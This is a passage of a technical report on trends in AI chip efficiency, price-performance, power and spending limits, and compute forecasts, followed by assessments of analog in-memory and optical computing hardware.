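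Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives energy figures that do not quite agree. It says leading chips become roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years, but growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years is growth of 29 percent a year. It also says NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32 percent a year, so 30 to 40 percent is a fair range.

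Estimates of growth in total capacity depend heavily on the period they cover. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October estimate, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, starts in 2024 and gives 2.5 times a year. The January estimate's period included 2023, when capacity additions grew about sixfold after the success of ChatGPT. Over five years, sales would grow about 390-fold at 3.3 times a year and about 98-fold at 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

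### How the window decides the trend

Price-performance shows the same problem more clearly, because buyers move from one chip generation to the next in bursts. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the accelerators sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From early 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went to the H100, price-performance grew only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

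The table compares these rates with those from an earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The last column shows what each rate would give if extended for fifteen years.

| Data | Period | Growth, % a year | Years to double | Gain over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best price-performance on sale each month | 2006–21 | 26 | 2.95 | 34 times |
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–21 | 33 | 2.46 | 70 times |
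| 26 GPUs used in AI research | 2006–21 | 40 | 2.07 | 150 times |
| Average accelerator sold | 2023 to mid-2024 | 6 | 12 | 2.4 times |
| Average accelerator sold | mid-2024 to 2025 | about 100 | 1 | 33,000 times |
| Average accelerator sold | 2023–25 | 49 | 1.7 | 400 times |

Epoch AI considered 2.5 years the most reliable doubling time for GPU performance per dollar in the 2006–21 data. Its 2026 overview of AI chips also gives a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The faster rate for GPUs used in AI research may only show that laboratories had started buying better GPUs.

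The interval of 36 to 66 percent covers much less uncertainty than a forecaster faces. It assumes a single growth rate and shows only how precisely twelve quarters of data determine it. Those quarters include only one big change of hardware generation. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, a span of two and three-quarter years. That is 40 percent a year, which is lower than the rate from the fitted line.

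The two studies also used different measures. The 470-GPU study used 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, which leaves out gains from shorter numbers. The newer study used bit-operations, the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score at both lengths.

NVIDIA's B200 and B300 show how much the choice of numerical precision matters. In Epoch AI's sales data, each counts as 2.53 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, but the B300 costs $43,000 and the B200 $37,000, which makes the B300 14 percent worse value. In the price-performance series, the B300 is 32 percent better value, because the series uses its 4-bit speed, which is about three times its 8-bit speed. If the series used the B300's 8-bit speed instead, price-performance would grow by about 30 percent a year between its first and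 last points, down from 40 percent. A developer gets the full gain only if its models work well in 4-bit arithmetic.

The series also mixes two kinds of price, using market prices for NVIDIA's chips but what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers for theirs. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer almost six times as many bit-operations per dollar as an H100, and part of that gap is NVIDIA's profit. If the world bought more TPUs, average performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress. Whole systems have improved more slowly than chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI summarises its findings as performance growing 2.5 times a year while hardware cost doubles. That implies performance per dollar rose only about 25 percent a year.

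Even FLOP/s may be the wrong measure for running models, as opposed to training them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. With these included, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Where the gains came from

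The end of Dennard scaling surprised forecasters who had extrapolated clock speeds without asking what made them rise. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a useful breakdown of what had made accelerators faster. He split a thousandfold gain in the speed of the company's best chips over about ten years into four factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
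| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
| Circuit design, mainly more complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| All four multiplied | 1,000 |

Shorter numbers gave the largest gain. A circuit that multiplies two whole numbers must combine every bit of one with every bit of the other. Two 32-bit numbers need 32 × 32, or 1,024, combinations, and two 8-bit numbers need 64, a sixteenth as many. The saving in the rest of the chip is smaller, because the wiring and memory needed grow only in proportion to the number of bits. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed.

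Complex instructions save energy on overhead, because a processor has to fetch and schedule every instruction, whether it does one multiplication or hundreds. Suppose fetching and scheduling an instruction uses 20 units of energy and each multiplication uses 1. With one multiplication per instruction, the total is 21 units per multiplication. With 16 it falls to 2.25, and with 256 to 1.08.

Without the contributions of shorter number formats and skipped zeros, the thousandfold gain shrinks to about 31-fold, or 41 percent a year. Improvements in the manufacturing process, which most people associate with Moore's law, contributed only about 10 percent a year.

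Dally's breakdown stops at the H100, which has a single piece of silicon about as large as a lithography machine can print. The B200 joins two such pieces in one package and uses a refined version of the same manufacturing process. It has 208 billion transistors to the H100's 80 billion, or 2.6 times as many, and 2.53 times the 8-bit speed, so speed per transistor did not improve in 8-bit arithmetic. Power rose from 700 to 1,200 watts.

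Buyers still got more performance per dollar, because the B200 costs only about 1.5 times as much as the H100. Since the cost of making a transistor has hardly fallen, a large part of this improvement probably came from NVIDIA charging less for each unit of silicon. NVIDIA's pricing is therefore a separate driver of price-performance that a breakdown of speed does not include.

### How much room each driver has

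Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers by 2025. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Each further halving, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, would roughly double speed if models still worked well enough. Shorter formats could perhaps make computing two to four times as fast as it is with today's mix of 8-bit and 4-bit work.

In the example of instruction overhead, going from 16 to 256 multiplications saves a factor of two, and further increases can save at most another 8 percent. Designers can still reduce other overheads in real chips, especially from moving data, but a second gain of 12.5 times from this source looks unlikely.

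Manufacturing should continue to help at the slow pace of recent density gains, about 1.8 times in ten years. Larger packages can make a single product several times faster, although the buyer pays for the extra silicon. NVIDIA's gross margin has been around 75 percent, so its prices are roughly four times what the chips cost it. Strong competition could cut those prices by up to a factor of four, but only once.

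These estimates provide a rough test of the 49 percent trend, which requires a 54-fold gain over ten years.

| Driver | Generous case | Moderate case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Shorter numbers | 4 | 2 |
| Circuit design | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lower margins | 4 | 2 |
| All four multiplied | about 58 | about 11 |
| Growth a year over ten years | 50% | 27% |

The trend of 49 percent a year continues only if every driver does about as well as it plausibly can. The moderate case is close to the long-run rate for GPUs. The figures in both columns are judgements, and a new source of gains could make them too low, as multiple exposures did for forecasts of lithography. A forecaster who extends the trend should be able to name that source.

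### The energy floor

Engineers warn about power more often than any other limit, so the lowest possible energy per operation matters. Published estimates of this minimum for CMOS differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because they are calculated with different things held fixed.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modern transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules (10^-18 joules) each time it switches. A complete digital multiply-and-add uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules (10^-12 joules) because it involves thousands of switching events and the wiring between transistors. Fetching a number from memory can use hundreds of picojoules. Better transistors alone therefore cannot make AI hundreds of times more efficient.

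Mamaluy and colleagues want new hardware that uses 1 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per operation, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times below today's accelerators. This comparison seems to overstate the improvement. They put today's accelerators at 10 to 100 picojoules, and the H100 does use about 10 picojoules for a 32-bit operation. But in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI developers now use widely, it can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 0.35 picojoules each. The target is only 3.5 to 350 times lower than that, though the gap is somewhat wider in practice because chips seldom run at their peak speed.

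The floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation that Katti and colleagues give for CMOS is already out of date for the shortest number formats. The B300 performs about 1.5 × 10^16 4-bit operations a second on 1,400 watts, which is 93 femtojoules each. Katti and colleagues support their floor by citing a 2023 paper by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, but that paper's central estimate was far lower, at about 0.2 femtojoules per 4-bit operation (4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule). Ho and his colleagues thought this was roughly 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time.

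A simple calculation shows how both figures can be reasonable. If a multiply-and-add takes 2,500 switching events at 40 attojoules each, it uses 100 femtojoules. Mamaluy and colleagues put the lowest reliable energy per switching event at about 0.4 attojoules, below which random heat causes too many errors. At that energy the same operation uses 1 femtojoule, and a 4-bit operation needs fewer events. So 100 femtojoules is a figure for present transistors, while the estimate by Ho and his colleagues is closer to a physical limit.

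Nobody has shown how to build chips near the lower limit. Because voltage has barely fallen for twenty years, switching energy now falls mainly through smaller capacitance. If efficiency still kept improving at recent rates, a 200-fold gain from 2023 would take 16 years at 40 percent a year or 21 years at one doubling every 2.7 years, so CMOS would reach the limit between about 2039 and 2044. Forecasters can probably ignore the physical limit over ten years, but not over fifteen.

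### Power, packaging, memory and money

Limited electricity supply can slow the growth of computing power even if each chip keeps improving. The accelerators sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. Efficiency gains have not reduced total demand. Computation per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same demand for electricity.

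Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, so a forecaster can see much of the capacity for 2028 in today's construction plans. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

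Electricity supply could grow much more slowly than the largest data centres. Suppose that the world's data centres used 500 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 1,000 in 2030, and that AI accounts for three quarters of the increase.

On these assumptions, AI's annual electricity use rises by 375 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI sites with 20 gigawatts of capacity use 175 terawatt-hours a year if they run constantly and 105 if they run at 60 percent, so AI's electricity use would grow to between three and five times its starting level. Efficiency gains of 30 to 40 percent a year would multiply the computing done per unit of electricity by 3.7 to 5.4 over five years. Together, these would allow 12 to 25 times as much computing, or growth of 1.6 to 1.9 times a year. Growth of 2.5 times a year would produce almost 100 times as much. If electricity use grew only three to five times, the growth of AI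 computing would have to slow well before 2030.

Memory and packaging can also limit how many accelerators manufacturers produce. Accelerators use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC combines with the processor in one package, and three companies make most of that memory. Epoch AI judged the memory to be perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. That December, an executive at Micron, one of the three companies, called the shortage the biggest gap between demand and supply in a 25-year career. Manufacturers usually ease such shortages by building more factories, so a shortage is a better reason to lower a two-year forecast than a fifteen-year one.

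Spending is a firmer limit on growth. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If the computing capacity sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually and price-performance improves 1.49-fold, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Five years of that growth would bring spending to about $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world's present economic output. Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. If a training run used 1 percent of the world's AI computing power and the share used by its successors doubled each year, a single run would need all of it in less than seven years.

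### How AI forecasts use these trends

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy assumed that effective FLOP/s per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. Cotra, as quoted by Epoch AI, expected progress to be slower than Moore's law had been but faster than the doubling every three to four years she had found for 2008–18.

The assumption has held up well. It implies a 2.1-fold gain from early 2023 to late 2025, and the actual gain was 2.5-fold in bit-operations, or about 2.1-fold if the B300 is scored on 8-bit speed. Extending the 2008–18 trend would have given about 1.7-fold. But price-performance accounted for only a small part of the growth in training compute, which came mainly from companies spending 3.5 times as much each year. A forecaster could therefore have predicted price-performance well and still misjudged how much computing AI developers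 would use.

Epoch AI's own forecasts extend only to 2030. In 2024 it examined power, chip production, data and communication delays, and concluded that developers could probably train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. On its 2026 dashboard, it still expects the main trends to continue until then. Colossus 2 could perform about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days if it ran at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed. Reaching the 2030 figure in a run of the same length would require about 20 times as much capacity, which means multiplying capacity by about 2.1 each year for four years. The forecast is still plausible, provided that sites keep growing at close to their recent pace or developers link several of them.

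AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and making more of them a factor of 1.65. The forecast implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI counted over 15 million, so it started out roughly right. The comparison is loose because the two groups do not count exactly the same chips.

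None of the three forecasts gives a date or a probability for a new computing paradigm. This matters little for forecasts that end in 2027 or 2030, because buyers have already ordered much of the hardware and a new kind of chip would need years to reach large volumes. But Cotra's report covers many decades, and its assumed doubling time does not depend on any particular kind of machine. A smooth trend of that length can implicitly include a replacement for CMOS, as Kurzweil's curve does.

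The *Compute Forecast* would also be hard to apply to a rival technology that did arrive. It includes only chips that reach a minimum number of bit-operations per second, both in total and per square millimetre of silicon. An analog machine has no fixed number of bits, so someone would first have to decide how many bits its precision was equivalent to.

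## Assessing analog in-memory computing

General-purpose analog computers, the successors of MIT's differential analyzers, fell out of use in the 1970s, but engineers have kept returning to analog hardware for matrix multiplication. An AI model repeatedly multiplies its inputs by the same stored numbers, called weights, and can tolerate small errors. Analog in-memory computing stores the weights in a grid of adjustable resistors and uses electric currents to do the arithmetic there.

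### How a grid of resistors multiplies

The grid has row wires and column wires, with a memory cell at each crossing. An engineer can set a cell's conductance (how easily current passes through it) to represent a weight. A multiplication takes four steps.

1. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage on one row.
2. Each cell passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, which is the input times the weight.
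3. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire and add up.
4. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns the total into a digital number.

Suppose two rows carry 0.2 and 0.3 volts, and the cells where they cross one column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens. The column's current is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 8 microamps. A second column with cells of 5 and 40 microsiemens gives 13 microamps at the same moment. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight with at least two cells and subtract one current from the other.

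A GPU keeps its weights in memory chips separate from its processor. Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst (2024), in *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?*, assume that reading such memory takes 3.7 picojoules per bit, or about 30 for an 8-bit weight. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules to multiply by that weight and add the result, so fetching a weight can take about 40 times as much energy as using it. The analog grid avoids this fetch because it multiplies by the weights where they are stored.

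GPUs use each weight several times per fetch, which spreads the energy of the fetch over several multiplications. If a GPU serves 64 users at once, the fetch adds only about 0.5 picojoules to each multiplication. The analog grid's advantage is therefore largest in a car or robot that serves one user. Some analog chips also have to reload their weights, because their type of memory takes up too much space to hold a whole model. According to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), analog hardware saves the most energy when a language model reads its prompt, which is mainly arithmetic. Memory traffic can reduce the savings when the model writes its answer.

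### What data conversion costs

If one conversion takes 1 picojoule and a column has 256 cells, the conversion adds about 4 femtojoules to each multiplication. Real converters can use more energy. The 8-bit converter in IBM's *A 1.92um-pitch current-controlled oscillator ADC array* draws 198 microwatts for 33 nanoseconds, or 6.5 picojoules, which would add about 25 femtojoules to each multiplication on a column of the same size.

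A longer column shares the cost among more cells but needs a more precise converter. The typical size of a sum of random terms grows with the square root of their number, so a column four times as long produces totals about twice as large. Telling them apart as finely as before takes one more bit. Sun and colleagues estimate the energy of an efficient converter, in femtojoules, with a formula that works out as

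energy ≈ 81 × bits + 0.00081 × 4^bits

The table applies it to 8-bit inputs, assuming that the converter keeps the full precision of the sum.

| Cells in the column | Bits needed | Picojoules per conversion | Femtojoules per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 1.7 | 104 |
| 64 | 11 | 4.3 | 67 |
| 256 | 12 | 14.6 | 57 |
| 1,024 | 13 | 55 | 54 |

At high precision, the conversion takes four times as much energy for each extra bit, but the column can be only four times as long, so the energy per multiplication stops falling at about 53 femtojoules.

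Designers can get below this floor by feeding in the inputs two bits at a time. A 256-cell column then needs only 6-bit conversions, and four of them use about 8 femtojoules per multiplication. But if each cell stores one bit, an 8-bit weight takes up eight columns, which brings the total back to about 61 femtojoules.

Another option is to accept less precise sums. Andrulis, Chen and colleagues simulated one such design running an image-recognition network in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (2024). Columns that summed 512 or 2,048 values, read with 7-bit or 8-bit converters, used the least energy overall. Columns of 8,192 values were efficient on large layers but wasted energy on small ones, which could not fill them.

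### Noise, drift and matrices that change

Cells never hold exactly the conductance engineers aim for. Readings fluctuate, and the stored values drift over time. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, IBM researchers stored 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million cells. Accuracy on language tests averaged 1.8 percent below the digital version's. Drift lowered accuracy by roughly another 5 percent over 30 days, and recalibration cut that loss to under 1 percent.

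Larger models can lose much more accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on analog arrays with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, its average score on their benchmarks had fallen from 74.4 to 27.0 percent.

Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the loss by spreading large values across several outputs. If four outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the converter's range must reach 8, which leaves coarse steps for small values. A suitable rotation turns the outputs into 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the range can be half as wide, and digital circuits reverse the rotation afterwards. With this and related changes, Phi-4 scored 72.2 percent in a simulation, without retraining. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel et al., 2025) describes the alternative of training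 language models to tolerate analog errors, which according to Karfakis and Gupta takes billions of tokens of text.

Transformers also multiply matrices that change with every input. In the attention step, the model compares each new word with numbers it computed from the earlier words, so the chip cannot store these numbers in advance. Karfakis and Gupta leave attention to digital circuits. *ROMER* (2026) instead describes keeping the numbers in analog arrays and writing new values as the text grows. If each word added 100,000 numbers and the chip wrote them one at a time in 100 microseconds each, each word would take ten seconds. Such a design needs much faster cells or many writes in parallel, and the cells must survive constant rewriting.

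### From Intel's ETANN to Mythic

Intel met several of these problems in 1989 with the Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network, or ETANN. The chip had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 weights, according to the Computer History Museum. WikiChip's *ETANN* gives its speed as 2 billion connections a second at about 1.5 watts, with sums precise to 6 bits. Rewriting a weight took hundreds of microseconds and gradually wore out the cell, so the chip suited only networks that were already trained.

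Few people had a use for ETANN, Intel's analog neural chip. A computing columnist wrote at the time that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Neural networks had hardly any commercial applications, so the chip's failure to sell is weak evidence about analog hardware itself. Intel's next neural chip, the Ni1000, is better evidence. Tech Monitor reported that it was all digital and that its makers claimed 20 billion operations a second.

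The startup Mythic revived the idea using flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones. Manners (2022), in *Mythic strapped for cash*, reported that the company had apparently run out of money after raising $165 million. Its vice-president of engineering wrote that this happened before it earned any revenue. Investors put in another $13 million in March 2023, according to EIS's *Mythic revived* (2023), and Mythic (2025) announced $125 million more in December 2025. The cash crisis shows that the company had not found enough buyers in time, but doesn't show that the chip failed technically.

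### The chips of 2022–26

The largest recent advance is in how many weights fit on a chip. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that bonds a logic chip onto flash memory with many layers of cells. It holds about 5 million weights per square millimetre, about 75 times as many as a 2023 IBM speech-recognition chip. This increase would reduce the silicon needed for Phi-4 from about 200,000 square millimetres to about 2,800, or three to four very large chips.

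The density has drawbacks. Only one of the 48 tested layers computes at a time, so using every weight once takes 48 rounds of 360 nanoseconds. The converters and control circuits occupy about 5 square millimetres, twenty times the area of the memory cells.

The table uses the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues and adds two NVIDIA accelerators at peak speed. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

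| Chip | Weights it holds | Accuracy lost, % | Femtojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, flash (2022) | 76 million | not given | 190 |
| IBM speech chip (2023) | 8.5 million | 0.9 | 50 |
| IBM 64-core chip (2023) | 4 million | 0.9 | 100 |
| Resistive-memory chip (2025) | 64,000 | 1.6 | 48 |
| IBM and Micron, flash (2026) | 24 million | 0.4 to 3.2 | 240 |
| Digital in-memory chip (2026) | 128,000 | no analog error | 16 |
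| NVIDIA H100, 8-bit (2022) | about 80 billion | no analog error | 350 |
| NVIDIA B300, 4-bit (2025) | over 500 billion | no analog error | 93 |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, mostly small ones. IBM and Micron's chip ran an image network with 11 million weights and lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when sorting pictures into 10 categories and 3.2 points when sorting them into 100. Its cells performed like 3- to 4-bit weights.

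The analog energy figures also cover only the analog arrays and the circuits around them. Narayanan and colleagues ran the rest of the network in software on other hardware, and IBM's speech chip has no digital processors for the remaining work. NVIDIA's figures include the whole accelerator's power. The comparison therefore favours the analog chips, yet the B300 uses less than half as much energy per operation as IBM and Micron's chip, although with 4-bit rather than 8-bit inputs.

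The digital in-memory chip challenges the case for analog. It does digital arithmetic next to the memory cells, so like analog chips it avoids moving weights during computation, but it needs no converters. It uses the least energy in the table, though that figure excludes reloading weights, which it must do often because its memory is small. Sun and colleagues modelled both approaches on four small AI models and found that they used similar amounts of energy once memory and data transfers were included. The digital version did more work per unit of chip area.

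Several companies have announced more efficient analog products. EnCharge is aiming for 200 trillion operations a second at 8.25 watts (Peddie, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, 2026), or 41 femtojoules per operation. TetraMem designed its MLX300 to hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights and is targeting 12 to 20 femtojoules per operation (Peddie, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, 2026). The Chinese firm Anatrix has a chip for a different task, solving matrix equations. It reported that the method cut the computation needed to update two AI models by 92 and 56 percent (Global Times, *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip*, 2026).

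### The case for analog, and the reply

Mythic, which makes the boldest claims, says its current design performs 120 trillion operations per second per watt, or 8 femtojoules per operation, and that this is 100 times better than the best GPUs. It also points out that it uses flash memory cells, which manufacturers have already shipped in the billions. This is an advantage over IBM's superconducting junctions or Cray's gallium arsenide, because the industry already knows how to make flash cells cheaply.

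A sceptic can point out that the chip Mythic's co-founder Dave Fick and colleagues presented in 2022 used 190 femtojoules, over 20 times as much as the company now claims. Mythic also says a multiply-add takes 1,000 times less energy on its chip than on a GPU, but 17 femtojoules is only about 40 times less than the H100's 700.

The work that stays digital also limits the gain. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) that matrix multiplication is 95 percent of the problem. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* that specialised chips face the same limit as extra processor cores, because work that can't use them gains nothing. If the 95 percent applies to energy, even multiplication that used no energy would cut the total only 20-fold. A 100-fold saving would also require the other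 5 percent to become at least five times as efficient, which helps explain why Mythic teamed up with Videantis, a designer of digital processors.

Energy is also only part of what buyers pay. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and a data centre draws twice the power of its chips, five years of electricity for a B300 costs about $12,000, compared with $43,000 for the chip. An analog chip that saved all of that electricity but had the same purchase price per operation would reduce the buyer's total cost by about a fifth. A buyer short of electricity would value such a chip far more. Chip area affects manufacturing cost, and the H100 does about four times as many operations per square millimetre as IBM and Micron's circuits, partly because it uses a newer manufacturing process.

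### Will the lead last?

The moving-target test estimates how much of a challenger's lead will remain when it goes on sale. The table assumes that analog systems reach data centres in 2031, that their designs don't improve before then, and that digital chips become 30 or 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. The last row uses studies, cited by Karfakis and Gupta, that projected 40 to 140 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's 2020 A100 for models that fit on the analog chips. That lead falls to between 13 and 47 times against the B200, which is about three times as efficient as the A100.

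| Analog claim and digital rival | Lead over the rival | Lead in 2031, digital improving 30% a year | Lead in 2031, digital improving 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic's claim, B300 at 8 bits | 33 times | 6.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Mythic's claim, B300 at 4 bits | 11 times | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| System projections, B200 | 13 to 47 times | 2.1 to 7.4 times | 1.3 to 4.4 times |

The choice of 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic changes the result threefold. Mythic's figure depends on results that nobody has yet shown on a large language model. IBM and Micron's chip has no lead over the B300.

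Analog designs will presumably improve too. In the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, though, energy per operation did not clearly improve between 2022 and 2026, while the number of weights per square millimetre rose enormously. Their chip was a prototype, and they expect to gain efficiency by removing test circuits. Another efficient array would be much weaker evidence than a whole system that ran a model with billions of weights, lost less than a point of accuracy and used several times less energy than a current accelerator.

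Analog would also benefit if digital chips improved more slowly. If their efficiency rose only 15 percent a year, analog's 11-fold lead in the table would still be almost fivefold in 2031.

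## Assessing optical computing

Analog AI chips can also multiply with light. Optical chips share the converter overhead and limited precision of resistor grids, so *The physics of optical computing* (2023) recommends working out how much of a design's benefit comes from analog arithmetic and how much from light itself.

### Two ways to multiply with light

A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam between two paths, delays the light in one of them, and joins the paths again. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other and waves out of step cancel. If two beams of strengths a and b enter, and the delay sets an angle θ, the two beams that leave have strengths

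a × cos θ − b × sin θ and a × sin θ + b × cos θ

An angle of 60 degrees sends half of a's strength to one exit and 0.87 of it to the other. (Power is the square of strength, so no power is lost: 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.)

An interferometer rotates a pair of numbers. Any matrix breaks down into a rotation, a stretch of each number and another rotation. Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues explain in *Metadevices that compute* (2026) that a network of interferometers can do the rotations, and components that dim each beam can do the stretch. Each rotation of N inputs takes N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 interferometers, or six for four inputs.

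*Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (2016) describes a chip with 56 interferometers, used to tell apart four vowels spoken by 90 people in a network with four neurons per layer. *Ultrafast single-channel machine vision based on neuro-inspired photonic computing* (2023) reports that a four-channel optical circuit scored 76.7 percent on a similar test, where guessing would score 25 percent. Two members of the 2016 team later founded the rival companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence.

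An interferometer network needs newly calculated angles for each new matrix. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that this calculation takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a 12-by-12 matrix. The attention step of a transformer constantly needs new matrices, so Zhu and colleagues consider the design unsuitable for it.

A simpler design passes light through a modulator and adds it up on a detector. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine of this kind, built by Microsoft researchers, that represents each input by the brightness of a tiny lamp. A lens spreads the lamp's light along a row of pixels, and each pixel passes on a fraction that represents a weight. A detector collects the light from each column. If two lamps have brightnesses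 of 0.8 and 0.6, and their pixels in one column pass on 50 and 25 percent, the detector receives 0.4 + 0.15, or 0.55. Brightness can't be negative, so a second modulator handles the negative weights, and electronics subtract its results from the first modulator's.

Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, proposed encoding the weights in light, as well as the inputs. One detector receives the sum of an input wave with amplitude a and a weight wave with amplitude b, and another receives their difference. Detectors measure power, which is proportional to amplitude squared, so subtracting the readings gives a signal proportional to (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab. The weights can then change as fast as the inputs.

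### Why a bigger matrix can cost less per multiplication

A digital chip spends energy on every multiplication, and so does a resistor grid, because each cell gives off heat. An optical chip spends most of its energy turning N inputs into light and reading N outputs, while the light does N² multiplications on the way. If one input and one output together cost E, the energy per multiplication is

E × N ÷ N² = E ÷ N

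Hamerly and colleagues estimated that E would be a few picojoules with components that would soon be available. If E is 3 picojoules, each multiplication uses 47 femtojoules with a 64-by-64 matrix and 3 femtojoules with a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix.

Photons arrive at random, and the resulting noise sets a minimum on the energy optical computing needs. In simulations of networks that read handwritten digits, Hamerly and colleagues found that layers of 100 neurons needed 5 to 10 photons per multiplication. Layers of 1,000 needed one or fewer, because each output averages over more inputs. One photon carries about 0.13 attojoules, millions of times less energy than an H100 uses to multiply and add.

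Some of the energy used per multiplication does not fall as the matrix grows. If the weights also arrive as light, the machine must prepare N² of them, although it can reuse them across a batch of users. At 1.5 picojoules per weight and 64 users, that adds 23 femtojoules per multiplication, eight times the energy used for the inputs and outputs of the larger matrix. Fetching the weights from memory adds about 500 femtojoules more, as it does for a GPU.

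Lost light also limits optical computing. If each interferometer loses 2.3 percent of the light, a beam that passes through the roughly 128 interferometers of a 64-by-64 matrix keeps 5 percent of its light. With a 128-by-128 matrix, 0.3 percent survives, so the laser has to be far stronger. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, each extra bit of precision also doubles the laser power needed.

### What light does badly

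Two beams that cross in glass hardly affect each other, so light can carry many signals at once but is poorly suited to steps in which one signal controls another. Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and most optical designs return to electronics for it. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a 2024 exception that keeps this step on the optical chip. No existing optical memory can hold a large model, so the weights stay in electronic memory.

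Optical components are also large, because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. According to Physics World, each of Lightmatter's 128-by-128 cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres, or about 0.02 square millimetres per multiplier. TSMC's N2 process fits more than six million transistors into that area. An H100 does about 25 times as many 16-bit operations per square millimetre as Lightmatter's cores. An accelerator costs more to buy than to power, so this lower density may matter more to buyers than the energy savings.

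### The first optical computers

Optical computing succeeded early in a narrow job. In the 1960s, engineers turned radar recordings on film into pictures using lenses, which can split an image into its component frequencies almost instantly. Digital computers began taking over the job in the late 1970s.

In 1978 Joseph Goodman's group at Stanford described a matrix multiplier made of lamps, a mask and detectors. By 1985, researchers had used this layout to run a neural network with 32 neurons. Microsoft's 2025 machine has essentially the same layout and 16 variables, though it is much faster and more precise.

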